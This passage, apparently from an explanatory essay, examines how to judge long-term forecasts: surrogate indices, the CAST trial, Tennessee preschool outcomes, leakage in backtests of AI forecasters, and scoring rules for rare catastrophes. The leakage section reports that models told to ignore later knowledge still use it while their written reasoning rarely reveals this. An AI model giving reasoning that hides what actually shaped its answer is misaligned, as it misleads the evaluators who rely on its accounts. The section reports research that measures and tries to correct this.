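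Better predictions of individual outcomes did not reliably give better estimates of effects. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 and had no clear relation to the size of the bias. A surrogate index, like the models that predicted who would get vaccinated, can be good at predicting who will earn more and still give a poor estimate of the treatment's effect.

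The errors seemed to grow by roughly 0.009 standard deviations for each additional year between the surrogates and the outcome, but the evidence was weak. If that rate were real and continued for ten years, the added error would be nearly as large as the average true effect. Complex treatments, which had several components or varied from person to person, also had larger errors than simple ones such as pills. That difference could easily be due to chance too, but preschool would count as a complex treatment.

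Bernard and colleagues suggest treating surrogate estimates as a reasonable lower bound on long-term benefits. Relying on that bound for a single decision is risky because the bias varied a great deal. For their best version without background facts, the bias averaged −0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If it followed a bell curve, nearly three in ten estimates would be too high. The sample probably also makes the method look better than it is, since researchers tend to run long follow-ups when early results are promising.

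The surrogate estimates had standard errors about half as large as those from the real long-term outcomes, because predictions leave out the later luck that makes actual earnings vary. But standard errors measure only chance variation, so an adviser could report a narrow range around an estimate that is half the true size.

### Treatments that never stop

A year of preschool ends, so its later effects are those that remain after it is over. Other policies, like the law requiring laboratory inspections, continue, so their later effects include what they are still doing at that point. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the ordinary surrogate index isn't designed for continuing treatments. If a company tests a new app feature for a few weeks, the index estimates the lasting effect of having the feature for those weeks and then losing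 it.

Huang and colleagues adapted the method by predicting how the surrogates would change in later periods while the treatment continued. They tested it on two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, by estimating later effects from the early data and checking the estimates against the later data. On average, their method had 59.8% less bias than two simpler ones, a standard time-series model and the assumption that the early effect would continue unchanged. This is good evidence that the method works for large companies that run many similar experiments. A new inspection law would provide far less data, and its effects might take decades to appear.

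### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat and killed patients

A minister relying on an estimate half the true size would still be right about the direction of the effect. The surrogate paradox is more dangerous because the treatment does harm even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate usually goes with a better outcome.

The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. As the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) explains, these survivors were known to be at higher risk of sudden death, but nobody knew whether suppressing the extra beats would reduce it. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats well. The researchers enrolled only patients whose extra beats had responded to drug treatment, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

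After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*. That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90% with the drugs and 95% with placebo. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 with the drugs and 16 with placebo.

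A surrogate index built from earlier patients' records would probably have predicted that the drugs saved lives, because patients with fewer extra beats lived longer. If extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them leaves the damage in place. That could explain why the drugs didn't help, but the additional deaths mean they also caused harm that the count of extra beats did not capture. The trial's final report could not identify the mechanism.

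The paradox can occur even when a treatment has no side effects. Suppose that for 20 children in every 100, each extra point on a test adds $100 to yearly earnings, while the other 80 would earn the same whatever their scores. In an older group with this mix, a point is worth $20 a year on average. A new preschool raises the scores of the 80 by five points and lowers those of the 20 by ten. The average score rises by two points, so the index predicts an average gain of $40 a year. But the 80 gain nothing and the 20 lose $1,000 each, an average loss of $200 across all 100. To avoid this mistake, researchers would need to know which children's earnings depend on their scores.

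### Preschool in Tennessee

Tennessee runs a statewide preschool programme for four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, applicants outnumbered places at 79 sites, which admitted children by lottery. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues followed 2,990 of these applicants to sixth grade, when most children are eleven or twelve (*Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior*, 2022).

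The early results were good. Brookings' *Expectations of sustained effects from scaled up pre-K* reports that, among 1,076 children whose parents agreed to additional testing, those who attended preschool were 0.32 standard deviations ahead on a combined achievement measure at the end of it. Kindergarten teachers also rated them as better prepared. *Impact of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program on Children's Literacy* (Pion and Lipsey, 2022) found gains at kindergarten entry in a separate statewide sample of 5,189 children, the largest in literacy.

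The other children had caught up by the end of kindergarten and were ahead by third grade. The table gives Durkin and colleagues' later results in standard deviations, where a negative number means that preschool lowered scores. Some children who were offered a place never attended, and about a third of those who weren't offered one got in anyway, so the estimated effect of attending is nearly twice the effect of an offer.

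| State test | Effect of an offer | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|---|
| Third grade, reading | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Third grade, maths | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Sixth grade, English | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Sixth grade, maths | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Sixth grade, science | −0.13 | −0.25 |

All of these except third-grade reading were statistically significant. Children with an offer were also more likely to have broken school rules by sixth grade (23.1% against 18.5%) and to be receiving special education (11.7% against 8.4%). The special education result shrank and was no longer significant when the researchers filled in missing data with estimates, but the test results held up.

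If one standard deviation corresponds to $4,000 a year in earnings, the gain at the end of preschool would predict about $1,300 more in yearly earnings, and the sixth-grade maths result about $1,300 less. An adviser reporting after one year would have recommended the programme, but one reporting after eight might have advised against it.

Durkin and colleagues suggest that the early tests mostly captured skills with a ceiling, such as knowing the 26 letters of the alphabet. Preschool taught these skills early, but other children learned them in kindergarten. Ordinarily, a four-year-old who knows all the letters may also have a large vocabulary and parents who read aloud, and those advantages last. Teaching the letters directly raises the score without providing those advantages. This would explain why the gains faded but not why they reversed. The two groups' later schools and teachers did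 not differ significantly in quality. One possibility is that large classes under close adult control keep young children from developing self-control, though Durkin and colleagues treat this as speculation.

Sixth-grade scores are themselves a stand-in for adult earnings, so the trial doesn't show that the programme will make these children poorer. Durkin and colleagues cite a sibling study of Head Start, the federal preschool programme, that found benefits in adulthood even though the gains in test scores had faded. A later analysis followed the same people for longer and found smaller benefits. It also found mostly negative effects among children who attended more recently.

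Test scores can also miss benefits. Bierman, Heinrichs and colleagues (2025), in *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes*, followed 356 children from Head Start classrooms, some of which had been randomly assigned to add a programme teaching social and emotional skills. In high school, children who had been in the programme had fewer behaviour problems (by 0.27 standard deviations) and fewer emotional symptoms. The improvement in behaviour came partly through earlier gains in social skills and greater parental involvement. The programme had no direct effect on grades or on-time graduation, so an index of academic results alone would have missed most of the benefit.

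The minister could therefore ask for measures of behaviour as well as test scores, and for forecasts at several ages. An adviser who expects preschool to raise earnings at forty by improving learning should also be willing to predict sixth-grade results, which would arrive in about eight years, early enough to change a programme that is still running. In Tennessee, sixth-grade results would have revealed the problem more than 25 years before the first earnings figures for age forty.

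### Where the records run out

The surrogate index can estimate a late outcome only if researchers have already observed that outcome in other people. To link early test scores to earnings at forty, the minister's analysts would need children's test records from around 1990, when today's forty-year-olds were four, and would have to assume that the same scores will predict the same pay in the 2060s.

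The tests of the method provide little evidence about that assumption. The comparison group in the job-training study looked for work in the same state during the same years, and in the nine development trials it came from the same villages and towns. So neither test covered the decades of economic change that separate today's preschoolers from people who are already forty.

Analysts can use more recent records by working in stages. They use one group to link preschool scores to earnings at 25, and an older group to link earnings at 25 to earnings at 40. But each stage needs its own surrogacy and comparability assumptions, and an error in the first stage carries over into the second.

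There may be no records for longer effects. The longest of the nine trials ran for 20 years, but the laboratory law in the earlier example might save lives for a century. An entirely new policy has a similar problem even over short periods, because it may work through something that nobody measured in the older group.

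## Testing advisers on questions from the past

Nobody can grade a forecast of what today's four-year-olds will earn at forty until the 2060s. But children who were four in 1985 turned forty in 2021, and tax records show what they earned. Researchers could ask an adviser to forecast those earnings using only what people knew in 1985. Such a test is a backtest, and it has four steps:

1. Choose a past date, such as 1 January 1985, and write questions about what happened later.
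2. Freeze the evidence by collecting newspapers, statistics and studies that existed on that date and blocking everything newer.
3. Ask the adviser for probabilities or ranges based on that evidence alone.
4. Compare the answers with the records, using a proper scoring rule.

A backtest can grade a 36-year forecast within days. An adviser who wrongly assumed that wages would keep growing at their recent rate could discover the mistake, change the method and try again from 1975.

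People are poor subjects for such tests because they can't forget what happened. Any adviser today knows that the Soviet Union collapsed and that computers changed office work. An AI model's information comes only from its training text and whatever it can look up, and its developers control both. In principle, they could build a forecaster trained only on text from 1984 or earlier. But the AI systems that people consult today were trained on text that covers most of what has happened since, so a careless backtest greatly overstates their forecasting ability. Live forecasting contests avoid this problem, but only for questions a few months ahead.

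### How the answers get in

Information from after the supposed forecast date can leak to a forecaster in several ways, most directly through a model's training data. Telling the model to ignore what it has read does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then gave them 477 forecasting questions. The answers to about 200 became known before any of the models' training ended, and the answers to the rest after all of it had ended. A model that followed the instruction should have done equally well on both sets, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between them.

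The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell within the training period of one DeepSeek model but after that of GPT-5.1. The DeepSeek model scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that were new to both. The gap remained when the models wrote out their reasoning under the same instruction. Over 98% of that reasoning did not refer to later events, so reading it would not have exposed the leakage.

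Search results can also reveal what happened later. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and limited Google's results to pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page still gave the answer outright, and on DuckDuckGo the figure was 55%. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search found a 2016 article with a list of related articles beside it, which mentioned a launch in December 2023.

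El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on 93 questions that opened after a model's training had ended. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.242 with leak-free pages, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly.

A search engine's ranking can leak information about later events even when the pages themselves are old. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The city's virology institute appeared prominently in the results, although it became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

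The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 2026, when she would have turned 100. A forecaster who knows the backtest is taking place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes by then. For the same reason, "Will there be a nuclear war before 2050?" could be included in a backtest today only if a nuclear war had already happened. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test.

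Questions that researchers write from old news reports have a related bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes the question of whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

Finally, developers know how history turned out and can select forecasters that fit it. Suppose the answers to all the questions in a backtest depend on a presidential election that was a toss-up at the forecast date. A forecaster who says 50% throughout gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). One who answers with 90% confidence, assuming a particular party will win, scores 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses, or 0.41 on average. But if developers build two versions, each betting on a different party, and keep whichever does better in the backtest,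 they will keep the one that scored 0.01, even though it has no special skill at predicting the next election.

Developers can make this mistake unintentionally, for example by adjusting a method until it handles the 2020 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing on several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event can determine the result of more than one test.

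### Estimating how much leakage improves a score

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, a paper from August 2026, give a formula for how far a backtest understates a model's true error. They assume that leaked information pulls an honest forecast some fraction w of the way towards the outcome, so that

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

If b is the honest forecast's Brier score, the leaked forecast scores (1 − w)² × b. The amount by which the backtest understates the error, averaged over the questions whose answers could have leaked, is therefore

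B = average of b × w × (2 − w).

Suppose a forecaster without later information would have given 40% to something that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. A model that has absorbed enough later information to move its forecast halfway to 100% gives 70% and scores 0.09, which reduces the penalty by three quarters. Moving 30% of the way, to 58%, would still reduce it by about half.

The benefit also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If an event happened, the score can barely improve when an honest forecast would have been 95%, but a pull of one half improves it by 0.68 when the honest forecast was 5%. Wars, slumps and pandemics surprise people and also get heavy news coverage, so a model's training data is likely to include a lot about the events that an honest long-range forecaster would have missed.

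In a real backtest nobody can observe the honest forecast or w. The usual check is whether a model does better on questions from before its training cut-off than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran an equivalent comparison on five leading models, using only questions whose answers came out after each model's cut-off. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061. The models could not have memorised the answers, but they knew more about the months closest to the end of their training. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage, however many questions there are.

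If researchers know a model's cut-off date, they can check whether its performance worsens suddenly there, because legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually while memorised answers stop abruptly. They can also compare the model with another that has not seen the answers and whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. If this comparison gives a reliable value for B, they add it to the measured Brier score.

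Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by creating leakage themselves. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's version included the outcomes of certain events. One document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well, though it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

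Among widely used models, GPT-5.5 showed a clear jump in error of 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. That estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cut-off, and it can't be used to correct a whole backtest. In the experiment with the two copies, the jump was 0.052, about twice the true average effect of 0.024.

A separate comparison of five models found no significant leakage, but it could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.10. Leading AI forecasters often differ by much less than that, so leakage too small to detect could still change which one appears best.

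### Keeping later knowledge out

One remedy is to save the evidence before anyone knows the answers. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, did this for Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had answers by December. They stored about 10,000 web pages for each question, and AI forecasters could search only those pages. The best of four standard AI agents scored 0.131 and the runner-up 0.143 (lower is better).

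Even with frozen pages, a model can still use what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to use knowledge of later events when it answered these questions. Each collection therefore becomes less useful as new models come out, and researchers need to keep making new collections.

FutureSearch, the forecasting company behind the benchmark, describes a new version with 1,907 questions in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). Testing a forecaster on all of them costs about $2,000 and takes hours, whereas a live tournament takes months. FutureSearch accepts that a team can overfit a benchmark by repeatedly adjusting its forecaster to do well on it, so it relies on live tournaments for the final verdict. The post describes results for forecasts 30 and 60 days ahead, but a 36-year forecast based on pages saved in 2025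 can't be scored until 2061.

Another remedy is to check the forecaster's reasoning one claim at a time. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) built a system that splits a model's explanation into separate claims and looks up when each became public. It discards any that are too recent, searches again for older evidence and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass. With an ordinary date-filtered search, 5% to 13% of the reasoning that influenced the forecasts came from later information, depending on the model. Checking the claims cut this to 1% to 2% and worsened Brier scores by at most 0.015.

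In a harder test, a model ranked five companies by how their shares would perform from December 2019 to June 2020, a period dominated by a pandemic that was unknown at the start. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. With date-filtered search, the model scored 0.724, but 73% of the influential reasoning was leaked. Checking the claims reduced the score to 0.613 and the leakage to 12%. Zhang and colleagues regard 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. That estimate is probably too high, because some leakage remained and the model's ranking may have been influenced by training data that its written reasoning did not mention.

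Developers can also train a model to leave knowledge from after the forecast date out of its reasoning. Zhang and Stadie (2026) did this in *TEMPO*, where a model wrote several answers to each training question. If any answer contained a claim from after the forecast date, the reward depended only on how few such claims each answer made. If none did, the reward depended on accuracy and good use of evidence. Leaked claims fell from 2–13% of all claims to 0.6–3.7%.

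This measure, too, covers only what the model writes down. After training, one model scored 0.630 on the pandemic-era shares. Before training, it had scored 0.497 on shares from a later period that it could not have read about. Zhang and Stadie see the difference as evidence of real forecasting skill, but it could also come from an unstated memory of the pandemic or from a difference in difficulty between the two periods. Li and colleagues' results are a good reason to take the memory explanation seriously.

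### Models that have read only old text

A model can't recall an event that its training data doesn't cover. In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English books, newspapers, patents and other documents from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

To see how the model handled the future, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. They measured how surprising each text was to the model, in bits per byte. In plain English text, each character is one byte, so a score of 1 means that the model gave each character a probability of about one half on average, given the text before it. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

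This fits the idea that more distant events are harder to foresee, but surprise at a text measures how low a probability the model assigned to those exact words, not to the event they describe. "Americans land on the moon" and "Apollo 11 touches down" describe the same event, but the second would probably surprise a reader from 1930 more, because the spacecraft's name would be new. That reader could have thought a moon landing quite likely by the end of the century and still have found the description strange.

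The test also used only events that happened, so it could not show whether talkie gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't, as a good forecaster does. To get a real forecast, researchers could ask talkie whether something will happen by a certain date and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". Zhang and Stadie obtained forecasts this way from the two copies in their leakage experiment. Levine and colleagues call their test an early attempt and plan to develop better ones.

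Talkie also learned some facts from after its cutoff date. An earlier, smaller version had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The full version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text for anachronisms, but modern documents can carry the wrong date, and old books can have newer introductions or footnotes. A backtest that asked Talkie whether Europe would have another great war would therefore show very little about its ability to forecast.

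TypewriterLM has an earlier cut-off, 1913, and about half as many parameters. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that it too assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after its cut-off, but they warn that this can't rule out leakage. They therefore asked several such models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025, and counted how often each gave the right year and correct details.

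The best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2% of events before its cut-off and 0.1% of those after it. Talkie did so for 34.5% and 0.0%. On a looser count that ignored the year, both models showed some knowledge of just under 1% of later events.

These rates may understate the leakage, since a model that can't recall most of the events it was meant to learn about would probably also fail to recall most of what had leaked. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. The catalogue dated each series by the year it began, so later volumes got past the filter.

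Models with more recent cut-offs can draw on much more text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces one trained only on text up to 1999, which researchers could already test on 25-year forecasts. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) describes monthly models for 2013 to 2024, although the July 2026 version of the paper has one model for each year. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 58% on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge, compared with 69% for a model of similar size with no date restriction.

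Models trained only on historical text also write less convincingly about the past than the best commercial models. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Those trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but commercial models were far better at writing their own answers.

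This is a problem for the minister because she would consult a leading system, and a backtest of a much weaker model is weak evidence of how well that system forecasts. If the weaker model did well, she would at least learn that the evidence available at the time was enough for a good forecast, but if it did badly, she couldn't tell whether the future was unpredictable or the model was too weak to predict it.

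### Only one past to test on

Even a powerful model with perfectly clean training data would have few long-run cases to forecast. The years since 1913 contain only three separate periods of 36 years: 1913 to 1949, 1949 to 1985 and 1985 to 2021. The first includes two world wars and the Great Depression, so a forecaster's score for that period could depend on a few guesses about those events.

Asking more questions about each period helps only up to a point. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions provide as much information about average accuracy as

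n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand questions are worth about ten independent ones, and a million would still be worth only ten. Starting new backtests in 1986 and 1987 adds little, because they would share nearly all their years with the one that began in 1985. Other countries provide more cases, but many of them went through the same wars, recessions and changes in technology.

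The records also don't show what would have happened if people had decided differently. A backtest can grade a forecast of what people who were four in 1985 earned in 2021, but not a forecast of how much preschool added to their earnings. Where researchers assigned preschool places by lottery decades ago, a model trained on older text could be tested on predicting the difference between the children who got a place and those who didn't.

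Researchers could ask a model trained on text up to 1913 how likely a major European war was by 1920, and score the answer. They could also ask how likely war would have been if Britain had promised early on to fight, but they couldn't score that answer, because Britain made no such promise. Most of the decisions that shaped the twentieth century raise the same problem, since they weren't made by lottery, which would have let researchers compare the effects of different choices.

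## Why scores cannot settle the chance of a rare catastrophe

The minister's two advisers disagree by a factor of 100 about the pandemic that laboratory safety might prevent. One puts the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100,000. Both forecasts are precise and every year brings an outcome, so an evaluator can work out Brier scores, where lower is better. After a year without the pandemic, the scores are

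first adviser: 0.001² = 0.000001

second adviser: 0.00001² = 0.0000000001.

The second adviser's score is better by about one millionth, which is almost no evidence of who is right. Even if the first adviser's figure is exactly correct, there is a 90% chance that a century will pass without the pandemic, leaving the second adviser with the better record.

A more direct way to measure the evidence is to compare the probabilities the advisers gave to what happened. The first gave a quiet year a probability of 0.999 and the second gave it 0.99999, so each quiet year favours the second adviser by about 1.001 to 1. These ratios multiply, and it takes about 2,300 quiet years for them to reach 10 to 1. A single pandemic would favour the first adviser by 100 to 1, but the minister wants to know which adviser is right before one happens.

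Using the logarithmic score instead would widen the yearly gap from a millionth to about a thousandth, but it would not shorten the wait, because that score adds up the logarithms of the same probabilities.

An event this unlikely can still be easy to score if there are many separate cases to observe. If the advisers were arguing about house fires, an insurer could collect the same amount of evidence in a year from 2,300 similar houses, provided they were too far apart for fire to spread between them. Evidence about global pandemics can't be collected this way because there is only one world to observe.

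### What an empty record rules out

When an event has never occurred in a record, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on its chance. If the event has the same chance p in each of n independent trials, the probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, and smaller when p is higher.

Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945. Treating each of the 81 years since then as a trial gives an upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. At that rate, countries would use nuclear weapons about once every 27 years, so the limit is not very reassuring. The record is consistent with any yearly chance from almost zero to about 3.7%.

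Even this limit depends on the years being alike and independent. If the danger varied, the limit applies roughly to the average over the whole period, which includes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and much calmer years. Next year could be worse than that average. If the years were not independent, perhaps because the same leaders and treaties kept the peace for decades, the record contains fewer than 81 separate trials and the true yearly chance could be higher.

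For the minister, laboratory safety and bed nets are equally good when the yearly chance of the pandemic is 1 in 10,000. The minister would need about 30,000 years of records without such a pandemic to conclude that the chance is lower.

### Forecasting every possible death toll

To learn more from each year, the minister could ask each adviser for a probability for every possible number of deaths from new diseases, not just one probability. A year with 40,000 deaths would then test the forecast too. She might hope that an adviser who forecasts ordinary years well also gets the tail right, meaning the part of the forecast that covers the very largest death tolls.

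Forecasts that agree about ordinary outcomes can differ a great deal in the tail. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented example of two forecasts of yearly water levels. Both have a median of 1 metre, but the number describing how slowly the tail shrinks is 1 in the first forecast and 1.1 in the second. The water level has a 1% chance of exceeding 99 metres in the first forecast and 138 metres in the second.

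Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that scores can't be relied on to expose errors about extreme outcomes. Under any proper scoring rule, adding a tiny amount of a much heavier-tailed forecast to the true one can give an expected score as close to the best possible as you like, even though the blended forecast is badly wrong about those outcomes.

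Suppose the true chance of more than x deaths in a year halves each time x rises by 100,000. An adviser puts 99.9% of the weight on this curve and 0.1% on a heavier-tailed one, where the chance of more than x deaths is 1/(1 + x/10 million)².

| Deaths in a year | True chance | Adviser's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 50% | 50% |
| More than 1 million | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| More than 10 million | Effectively zero | 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000 |

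The nets are the better choice under the true curve, while the laboratories are better under the adviser's forecast. Yet the adviser gives every possible death toll at least 99.9% of the probability that the true curve gives it. Under the logarithmic score, the adviser's penalty in any year therefore exceeds a perfect forecaster's by at most −ln(0.999), or about 0.001. It would take at least 2,300 years of death tolls to produce 10-to-1 evidence against this forecast. If the adviser gave the heavier curve a weight of one in a million, it would take at least 2.3 million years.

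The general proof is short. Let G be the true distribution, H one with a heavier tail, and F = (1 − λ)G + λH the blend. Write S(F, G) for the average penalty of forecasting F when outcomes follow G. Because honest forecasts have the lowest average penalty both when outcomes follow F and when they follow H,

S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The part in square brackets is a fixed number, so the gap approaches zero as λ does. But however small λ is, the ratio of the probability F gives extreme outcomes to the probability G gives them grows without limit as the outcomes become more extreme. The theorem requires only that the average penalties are finite and that forecasters may submit blends.

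Asking for a single number that describes the tail doesn't work either. Suppose the only allowed answers are "light" and "heavy". A mixture of a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution has a heavy tail however small the heavy-tailed share is, but average scores change gradually as that share rises. If "light" scores better when the share is zero and "heavy" scores better when it is 100%, the two must tie somewhere in between, even though "heavy" is the only right answer there. Brehmer and Strokorb use this argument to prove that no scoring function always gives the correct answer a better average score than every wrong answer.

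Despite the theorem, enough outcomes would reveal any particular wrong forecast under a strictly proper rule, including one with a bad tail. But nobody can say in advance how many outcomes are enough. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people often need something less extreme, such as the annual death toll with a 1% chance of being exceeded. Scoring rules exist for that, although a century of data would contain only about one year above that toll.

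### Using several scores at once

Using many scoring rules also fails, even though a blend designed to do well on one rule might do badly on another. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. Suppose a collection of proper rules guaranteed that every forecast with too heavy a tail would score worse than the true distribution by some minimum amount on at least one rule. Then, for any forecast with too light a tail, the score gaps across the collection would have no upper limit, whether the tail was slightly or far too light.

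A finite set of scoring rules with finite average penalties can't have unlimited gaps, so it can't offer the guarantee. An infinite set might, but Allen and colleagues see no use for one, because it would only separate right tails from wrong ones. The minister's advisers are probably both wrong to some degree, so this wouldn't tell her which of them is closer.

### Checking the tail directly

Allen and colleagues propose a check called tail calibration, which compares forecasts with outcomes above a high threshold in two ways:

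- **Occurrence:** the number of outcomes above the threshold should match the sum of the probabilities that the forecaster gave for exceeding it.
- **Severity:** among the outcomes that do exceed it, the sizes should be spread as predicted. One in ten, for example, should fall in what the forecaster considered the worst tenth of such cases.

A forecast is tail calibrated if, as the threshold for an extreme event rises, its predictions of how often such events happen and how severe they are both converge to what is observed. Both conditions are necessary. For example, a forecaster who doubles every probability in the tail can still be right about severity, but will predict twice as many extreme events as happen.

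They tried the check on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. Two statistical methods for correcting a weather model's output had nearly the same average score. The one that scored about 1% better seriously underestimated heavy rain. The other, which used a curve designed for extremes, came much closer, although it failed some of the formal tests. The highest threshold, 15 millimetres, left roughly 400 outcomes to examine, which is enough to check rainfall forecasts but far more than anyone will ever have for global pandemics.

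Another approach still uses scoring rules, but applies them only to the largest outcomes in a sample. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) divides each of these outcomes by a cut-off, which is the largest outcome outside the group. In heavy-tailed data, the share of these ratios that exceed r is close to r^(−1/γ), where γ is the tail index and a larger γ means a heavier tail. If γ is 1, half of the largest outcomes should be more than double the cut-off, and if γ is 0.5, only a quarter should be. An ordinary scoring rule can then compare the values of γ that different forecasts imply. Blending in a little of a heavier-tailed curve no longer helps a forecaster, because even a 0.1% share gives the whole forecast that curve's γ, and the forecast is scored accordingly.

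The method needs many independent outcomes from a single heavy-tailed distribution, and the evaluator must choose how many count as the largest. With too few, the result depends on luck, and with too many, it includes ordinary cases that don't follow the formula. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger used the method to rank five forecasts of American car-injury claims. The ranking changed when they divided the policyholders by one characteristic, which suggests that even these claims did not all have the same tail.

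Neither method is much use for judging forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened. After a century without the minister's pandemic, the first adviser will have predicted a total of 0.1 pandemics and the second 0.001. None will have occurred, so the ratio of observed to predicted pandemics is zero for both, and there are no cases in which to check severity. An evaluator could apply the 2026 method to smaller outbreaks and extend the curve to 10 million deaths, but that assumes the same pattern continues far beyond the largest outbreak in the data. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus might follow a different pattern, like the heavier curve in the blended forecast. That curve could be correct even if it has produced no outcomes so far.

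### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

People often examine forecasts only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were later acquitted. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it.

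Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) why this is a bad way to choose an adviser. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each combining a part that a skilled forecaster could predict with a larger part that was pure chance. Of their three forecasters, the perfect one used all the available information, the unconditional one always predicted the long-run average, and the extremist added a large constant to each of the perfect forecaster's predictions.

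| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist, a forecaster who always exaggerates, is by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. In most of those cases, chance pushed the result well above anything the evidence supported, so the exaggerated forecast came closest. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but few people would say that pandemics or financial crises are.

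The same thing could happen to the minister. Suppose a third adviser says every year that the chance of the pandemic is 50%. In the year it strikes, this adviser's Brier score is 0.25, while the adviser who said 1 in 1,000 scores 0.998. Anyone who looks only at that year will prefer the third adviser, even though that adviser also scored 0.25 in every quiet year, when the other scored almost zero.

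Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that emphasise high outcomes but still count every occasion. One such rule adds up the errors in the forecaster's probabilities of exceeding each level above a threshold, so exaggerating those probabilities worsens the score in ordinary years too. Under this rule the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is again better. But the unconditional forecaster scored 0.019, so the rule clearly marked down the extremist but did little to distinguish skill from ignorance. In some of their other simulations, such rules were no better than ordinary ones at identifying the right forecast, and when the threshold was extreme they did much worse than the plain logarithmic score.

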